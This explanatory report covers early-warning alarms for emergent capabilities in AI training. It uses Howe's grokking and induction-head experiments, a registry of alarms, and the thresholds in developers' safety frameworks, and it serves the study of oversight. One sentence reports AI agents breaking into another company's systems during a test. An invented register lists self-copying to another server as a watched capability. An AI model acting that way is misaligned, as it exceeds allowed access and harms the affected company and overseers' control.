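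Thresholds that Howe fitted in one grokking domain did not work in another. In the 188 runs, adding layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales a network's internal activity, cut the median time to grokking from about 20,000 epochs to 6,250. In ordinary training with the weights held at a constant total size, raising that size by 10 units slowed grokking about 31-fold. A threshold set in weight units or training steps is unlikely to work across differences this large.

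Howe also tuned a monitor to give no warnings in blocked runs, and it stopped detecting real transitions when the training changed. It would still have scored perfectly on a test made up only of controls, so every check on a new setting needs some runs in which the model gains the capability. Howe recommends repeating the check for each monitor.

The list of failures is long. Before running the tests, Howe wrote down "kill criteria", results that would count as a failure of a main claim. Four of these results occurred, and they are the first four rows of the table.

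| What Howe tested or assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Some indicator can forecast grokking on arithmetic with at most 5% false alarms | Hard controls gave stronger signals than real transitions |
| Thresholds carry over from one grokking domain to another | They worked only where Howe had fitted them |
| A probe can forecast grokking without correct answers | It had detected the intervention |
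| Either the learning rate or the batch size alone sets the gap between alarm and event | Both changed it by about the same factor |
| The previous-token head alone is a safe alarm | It fired in 10 of 10 hard controls |
| A fixed number of steps separates alarm and event | The number changed with the settings |
| The precursor and the loss behave as predicted in the public Pythia models | The precursor came earlier, and the loss forecast better, than predicted |
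| Hard controls also produce false alarms in the simpler language | They did not |
| Rank correlation alone can compare two indicators | It rewarded a loss threshold with almost no lead |
| Half of a run's highest score is a good event criterion | Outliers moved the event, twice |
| One control run is enough to fit a limit on false alarms | The fitted limit was meaningless |

Publishing such a list makes the remaining results more believable, because a reader can see how many ideas Howe tried. Howe compared many candidate indicators for grokking, but took the precursor for induction heads from a mechanism that researchers had worked out years earlier, before Olsson and colleagues published their 2022 study. That left much less opportunity to find an induction-head indicator that worked by luck.

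### Which conclusions survive

The best-supported positive finding is that, in small two-layer networks, the previous-token head forms well before the network can continue repeated sequences. This order held for every seed at the original setting and across large changes in learning rate and batch size, and Hoogland and colleagues saw it in a network trained on real text. At the original setting, the head also gives earlier warning than the training loss, and the difference, 975 steps compared with 50, is too large to depend on small choices in the analysis.

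The evidence that the simple alarm fails is just as strong. It gave false alarms in all ten hard controls, which would be very unlikely if its true false-alarm rate on such controls were below about 74%. A previous-token head alone is a sign that one part of the mechanism is in place, but it doesn't show that the rest will follow.

The results give some support to the proportional rule for timing, under which the gap grows roughly in proportion to the time already taken. The rule was tested at a new learning rate, where it could well have failed. But five runs are very few, and the wide intervals made success easier. Claiming that the forecasts are precise would require narrower intervals and more test runs.

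The combined rule is promising but has the weakest support of Howe's main claims. Another team could test it with new hard controls, preferably using a different artificial language, since Howe repaired the rule for one kind of misleading language and it may fail on another. Computing time should not be an obstacle, since the 95 runs in the earlier grokking paper took about 5.5 hours on the same model of graphics card.

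A test by another team would also settle doubts that come from having a single author. Howe froze the rule before the test runs existed, so the tests were blind in that sense, but Howe also wrote the rule, chose the settings, and trained and scored the networks. The registrations are in Howe's own repository, not an independent registry. Scoring left little room for judgement because Howe's scripts generate every number in the paper from the saved results, but choosing which settings to test left more room, as the fixed offset showed.

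It is unknown whether the timing holds in larger models. Howe found that the precursor came first in three families of public models, and that one OLMo-2 model had the precursor but not the capability after a billion tokens. This supports the order but gives only a rough idea of the lead. If the alarm comes 84% of the way to the event, each checkpoint has to come less than about 19% later than the one before to guarantee that one falls between the alarm and the event. Public checkpoints are often much sparser. For example, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) reports measurements of one Pythia model at 1.1 billion tokens and next at 6.3 billion, and the model's induction heads appeared somewhere in that gap.

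Xu also found an apparent exception to the order. An OLMo model had at least three induction heads by 23 billion tokens but did not reach 30 previous-token heads until 117 billion. The two findings are compatible, because the mechanism needs only one previous-token head, and a model reaches 30 much later than it reaches one. But they show how much the apparent order can depend on the definition of the precursor.

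The same data support Howe's decision to define the event by what the network can do. In an OLMoE model, the two strongest early induction heads had almost completely lost the pattern by the end of training, while other heads took over. A monitor that tracked those two heads would have indicated that the capability had disappeared.

These results do not show that other capabilities can be forecast. Induction heads have a known mechanism with an identifiable early part, but that part alone was not a reliable alarm. Grokking on modular addition also has a well-understood mechanism, but Howe's indicators failed there against hard controls, so understanding how a finished network works does not guarantee a usable warning.

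## Applying measured error rates to a single large training run

Howe trained 118 small language models to test how well one kind of alarm works. A company training its largest model has only one run and, as Howe points out, no copy of that run with the capability blocked. The company also changes its training method between models. According to the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, advances in reasoning can now unlock new capabilities with less training than before. An alarm calibrated on the older method might not have time to fire.

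The developer therefore can't simply use a published error rate, such as the one Wang and colleagues measured in short runs on small networks.

### What could carry over

| Result from small runs | Could it hold for a large run? |
|---|---|
| An alarm fails for a known reason | Probably, if the same cause is present |
| One part of a mechanism forms before another | Plausibly, if the large model uses the same mechanism |
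| The alarm comes at a fixed fraction of the way to the event | Unknown |
| A threshold in training steps or weight units | Unlikely, since such thresholds often fail after a change of settings |
| Detection and false-alarm rates | Not without tests at other sizes and with other training methods |
| The share of runs that gain the capability | No, because it changes with size |

An alarm's failures in small runs are more likely to carry over to a large run than its successes. Howe's simple alarm fired in all ten hard controls because the previous-token head had another use, as that head probably would in a large model trained on English text. An alarm that never fired falsely in small runs could still do so in a large one, because a larger model trained on more varied data may contain many triggers that the small runs lacked.

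The base rate, the share of runs that gain the capability, is the measured rate least likely to carry over to a large run. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the runs split into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that could not. The share of successful runs mostly grew gradually with size, even where the most common result jumped suddenly. An alarm's chance of being right would therefore change with size even if its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

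The timing of the predicted event can also change. OpenAI treats any single test of a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because better tools and prompts can improve the same model's performance. A finished model could therefore gain a dangerous capability without further training, and no indicator measured during training could predict when.

### Fleets at several sizes

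Researchers can check whether error rates change with model size by repeating the whole test at several sizes, with many runs at each size that differ only in their random seeds. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 2% for models with 10 million parameters, 4% at 100 million and 8% at a billion. If it keeps doubling with every tenfold increase in size, it will reach 32% at 100 billion. Pooling equal numbers of runs from the three tested sizes would hide this trend and give a rate of just under 5%.

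A trend like this is easy to miss with a small fleet. An alarm might fire falsely in 1 of 20 controls at one size and 5 of 20 at the next, a fivefold increase in the observed rate. Even if the true rates were equal, at least five of the six false alarms would occur at the second size about 9% of the time.

A more demanding test is to predict the error rates at the next model size before training any models of that size. If the prediction fails, the developer has no basis for extrapolating further. If it succeeds, it supports extrapolating one more step up in size, but the largest models may be several steps away.

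### Public runs with several seeds

Few researchers can afford to train so many models, but some sets of runs are available to download. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new training runs of the Pythia language models. Together with the original runs, these give ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run has 154 checkpoints, so anyone can calculate an indicator throughout training without training a model themselves.

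Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used these runs to find out when models learn to continue a repeated pattern. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Some of the smaller ones had not learned it by the end of training. These could serve as controls with the same settings as the successful runs, although they are censored, since the models might have learned it later. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models learned the task, which leaves no such controls at the sizes where a false-alarm rate would be most relevant. Researchers could still measure detection at these sizes, but catching 10 of 10 events would show only that the detection rate is probably above 74%.

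The gaps between checkpoints are another obstacle. Early in training, the checkpoints come at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. In all five of the Pythia suites that Howe examined, the ability to continue repeated sequences appeared between the same two checkpoints, at about 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens. Howe concluded that public suites can't test forecasts for individual seeds, partly because each setting had only one run. *PolyPythias* includes multiple seeds, but its checkpoints have the same spacing, so this event probably falls in the same gap in most of its runs.

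Capabilities that appear later in training are more promising to test. In Howe's small networks, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the event. Nobody has shown that other capabilities follow the same pattern, but if they did, the checkpoints would be close enough together to separate the alarm from the event for events after about step 6,000.

Baherwani and colleagues also found that the relevant attention patterns appeared between the same two checkpoints as the capability. Copying the patterns into the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance, so they are probably part of the cause. But the checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the patterns would have given any warning.

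To save computing time, Baherwani and colleagues searched for each event by repeatedly halving the range of checkpoints. This works only if a model never loses a capability after gaining it. They confirmed this for their tasks, but Howe found that a 70-million-parameter Pythia model partly lost its induction heads late in training. Anyone studying a new capability should therefore test every checkpoint in at least a few runs.

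Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in their training loss and ended with unusual accuracy. They are useful for checking whether an indicator mistakes unstable training for an approaching capability, although two runs are too few to reveal an error that happens rarely. All 50 runs used the same training method, so they can't be used to test how an alarm would respond to a new method.

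### Blocked runs at intermediate scale

Where natural controls are not available, blocked runs can replace them. Howe considers a library of blocked runs the most useful thing large developers could take from the induction-head study, and argues that the same blocking methods would in principle work at any size.

Limited computing time forces a choice between many small control runs and a few large ones. If an intermediate model takes 1% of the main run's computing time, ten blocked runs add 10%. Even if none of the ten produces a warning, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 controls without a warning, which would add 59%. With models that take 0.1% of the main run's computing time, 59 controls would add about 6%, but the results would have to hold across a larger difference in model size.

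Broad capabilities are also much harder to block than induction heads. To create a control for finding security flaws, a developer could remove computer code from the training data, but that would weaken many other abilities too. If an indicator gave no warning in such a run, the reason might be that the model was less capable overall. Howe also notes that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor, so it may be unclear what a hard control should contain.

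Zhao and colleagues used a method that could reduce the computation needed for control runs. They took two existing language models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They then trained 80 copies on each of several mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most copies of the smaller model failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, some copies succeeded and others failed, and above 20% they all succeeded. Copies of the larger model succeeded consistently at 10%, but showed the same split when the share of questions was smaller.

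Researchers could therefore adjust the data at each size until about half the runs fail, which would restore the natural controls that disappear as models grow. The weakness of the 80 copies is that they all inherit most of their weights from one model. They show how an alarm behaves when that model relearns a skill, but the alarm may behave differently when a new model first learns it.

### A register of capabilities and alarms

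A developer can also build up a record from its own large runs. Before training, it lists every capability it will watch for, with an event criterion, an alarm rule and a deadline, such as the next full assessment of the model. It then records every alarm and outcome, including the capabilities that never appeared. Here is an invented example for one model:

| Capability watched | Alarm | By the deadline | Score |
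|---|---|---|---|
| Finds flaws in well-protected software | 3 March | Appeared on 20 April | Hit |
| Persuades people to change a firmly held view | None | Appeared on 2 May | Miss |
| Copies itself to another server | 10 March | Did not appear | False alarm |
| Designs a working laboratory procedure | None | Did not appear | Correct silence |
| Completes a month-long research project | 15 March | Developer stopped training on 16 March | Undecided |

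Scoring is now by capability instead of by run, so a single model can supply both events (capabilities that appeared) and controls (capabilities that did not). The false-alarm rate is the share of controls that set off an alarm. The last row needs its own category because the developer's response may have prevented the event.

Each capability should count once, however long its alarm lasts. *Early warning of road icing* instead counted false alarms at every half-hourly check, so one mistaken warning that lasted three hours would count as six.

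The list of capabilities also affects the result. Adding 50 capabilities that nobody expects to appear would lower the false-alarm rate without improving the alarm, and splitting one capability into ten narrow skills could turn one hit into ten. An outside group could choose the list, or at least approve it before training starts.

Capabilities in the same model also tend to appear together, so they provide less evidence about an alarm than the same number of independent events would. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that earlier research found several kinds of attention head forming in Pythia models between 2 and 10 billion tokens, a span of less than 3% of training. An alarm that detected only the end of the earliest phase of training could score a hit for all of them.

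Suppose a register covers m capabilities that did not appear in one model, and false alarms for any two of them have a correlation of ρ. As with runs that share a seed, the equivalent number of independent capabilities is approximately

m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.3, 28 capabilities provide about as much information as 3 independent ones. If none of the 28 set off an alarm, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is therefore about 63%, rather than the 10% obtained by treating all 28 as independent.

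Watching more capabilities in the same model hardly helps, because they can never count as more than 1/ρ independent controls, or 3.3 in this example. To reach the equivalent of 59 silent independent controls, the developer would need about 20 models with 28 such capabilities each, and more if successive models share data and methods, as they usually do.

### Warning thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

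Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published frameworks that link stronger safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Their thresholds rely mainly on test results and expert judgement rather than precursors inside the network, but they too can miss a dangerous capability or raise a false alarm.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind uses, has the most explicit warning system. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model without further safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The gap between an alert threshold and a critical level is the "safety buffer", whose size the framework does not specify.

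A developer could estimate from its own history how often a buffer would fail. A buffer fails when a model improves by more than the buffer allows between two assessments. If this had not happened in any of the last 12 intervals, the upper limit on the chance of it happening in the next would be 22%, assuming progress continues as before. A faster training method could make that assumption false.

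When a model sets off an alert but its capabilities turn out to be "distant" from the critical level, Google may move the threshold, which is a sensible way to correct one that is too low. But a register should still count the original alert as a false alarm if the capability doesn't appear by the deadline, and should start a new record for the new threshold. Otherwise the developer could erase each false alarm by adjusting the rule that produced it.

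In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI aims for evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Recall is the detection rate, and precision is the share of alarms that are right. The framework gives no figure for either. Even a measured precision would need regular updating, because it depends on how common the capability is. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, and may follow the tests with a "deep dive", such as expert testing or laboratory studies.

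Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. An earlier version allowed Anthropic to deploy a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which leaves the margin open to interpretation. The current policy quantifies one threshold, a doubling of the rate of AI progress that plausibly results from automated research, but this defines the event itself rather than a warning of it. Anthropic adds that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible.

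None of the three companies attaches a measured false-alarm or miss rate to these thresholds, partly because the events are too new for anyone to have measured a detection rate. The companies could still publish how many alarms they have had and what happened after each one. Anthropic's regular risk reports would be a natural place for this, since they must already include a review of past reports and decisions.

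OpenAI has published one alarm and its outcome. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that the model had reached that level.

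This would count as a hit in a register, with a lead of 25 days, if the event is defined as OpenAI's formal decision. But Astra may well have had the capability on 7 August, in which case the alarm detected an existing capability rather than forecasting a new one. The alarm was still useful because OpenAI had time to strengthen its safeguards before release. Calculating an error rate would require a list of the other alarms and of the capabilities that appeared without an alarm.

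### Acting before the error rates are known

Waiting for validated error rates could mean discarding correct warnings. If a register needs 20 models, the training method will probably have changed several times before the register is complete. A developer who ignores an unproven warning in the meantime might release a dangerous model and may not be able to undo the harm.

An unvalidated alarm can justify some responses but not others. Suppose the chance that an alarm is right could be anywhere between 5% and 50%. If an extra test is worth running whenever the chance is above 2%, the developer should run it, because the whole range is above that threshold. If pausing the whole run is worthwhile only above 30%, the decision depends on where in the range the chance lies, which nobody has measured. The extra test can provide evidence for or against a pause.

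In August, besides running extra tests, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. Some of that summer's slowdown came from a separate incident, in which AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Still, OpenAI paused work and expanded monitoring before it had confirmed the capability. Its alarm came from expert assessments and direct tests of Astra's hacking and coding skills, which are much stronger evidence than an unvalidated precursor inside the network.

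An alarm that stays silent is harder to use. Suppose a developer gives a capability a 10% chance of appearing, and the alarm has the rates that Wang and colleagues measured, 80% detection and 50% false alarms. Silence would lower the chance to about 4%. But they measured detection on only five transitions, so the true rate could be just 28%. Silence would then raise the chance to about 14%, because the alarm would stay silent more often before a transition (72%) than in a control run (50%).

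OpenAI wants developers to document the safety of large reinforcement-learning runs (training by reward) before continuing them. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases, meaning structured arguments backed by evidence, as an aspiration, and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult. In such a case, the absence of an alarm should count as almost no evidence of safety until the developer knows how often the alarm misses a new capability.

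Follow-up tests can gradually supply the missing error rates only if the developer also tests some capabilities that set off no alarm. OpenAI's framework allows its safety advisers to recommend no further action when automated scores stay below their thresholds, although it also calls for periodic deep dives to check the automated tests. Choosing some of the below-threshold cases at random would make these checks much more informative.

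Suppose a developer watches 100 capabilities across several models. Twenty set off alarms, and thorough tests confirm 8 of them. The developer also tests 8 of the 80 that set off no alarm, chosen at random, and finds that one is present. That suggests about 10 misses among the 80, which would put the detection rate near 44% (8 of 18). If the developer had tested only the 20 that set off alarms, it would have found no misses, and the detection rate would have looked like 100%.
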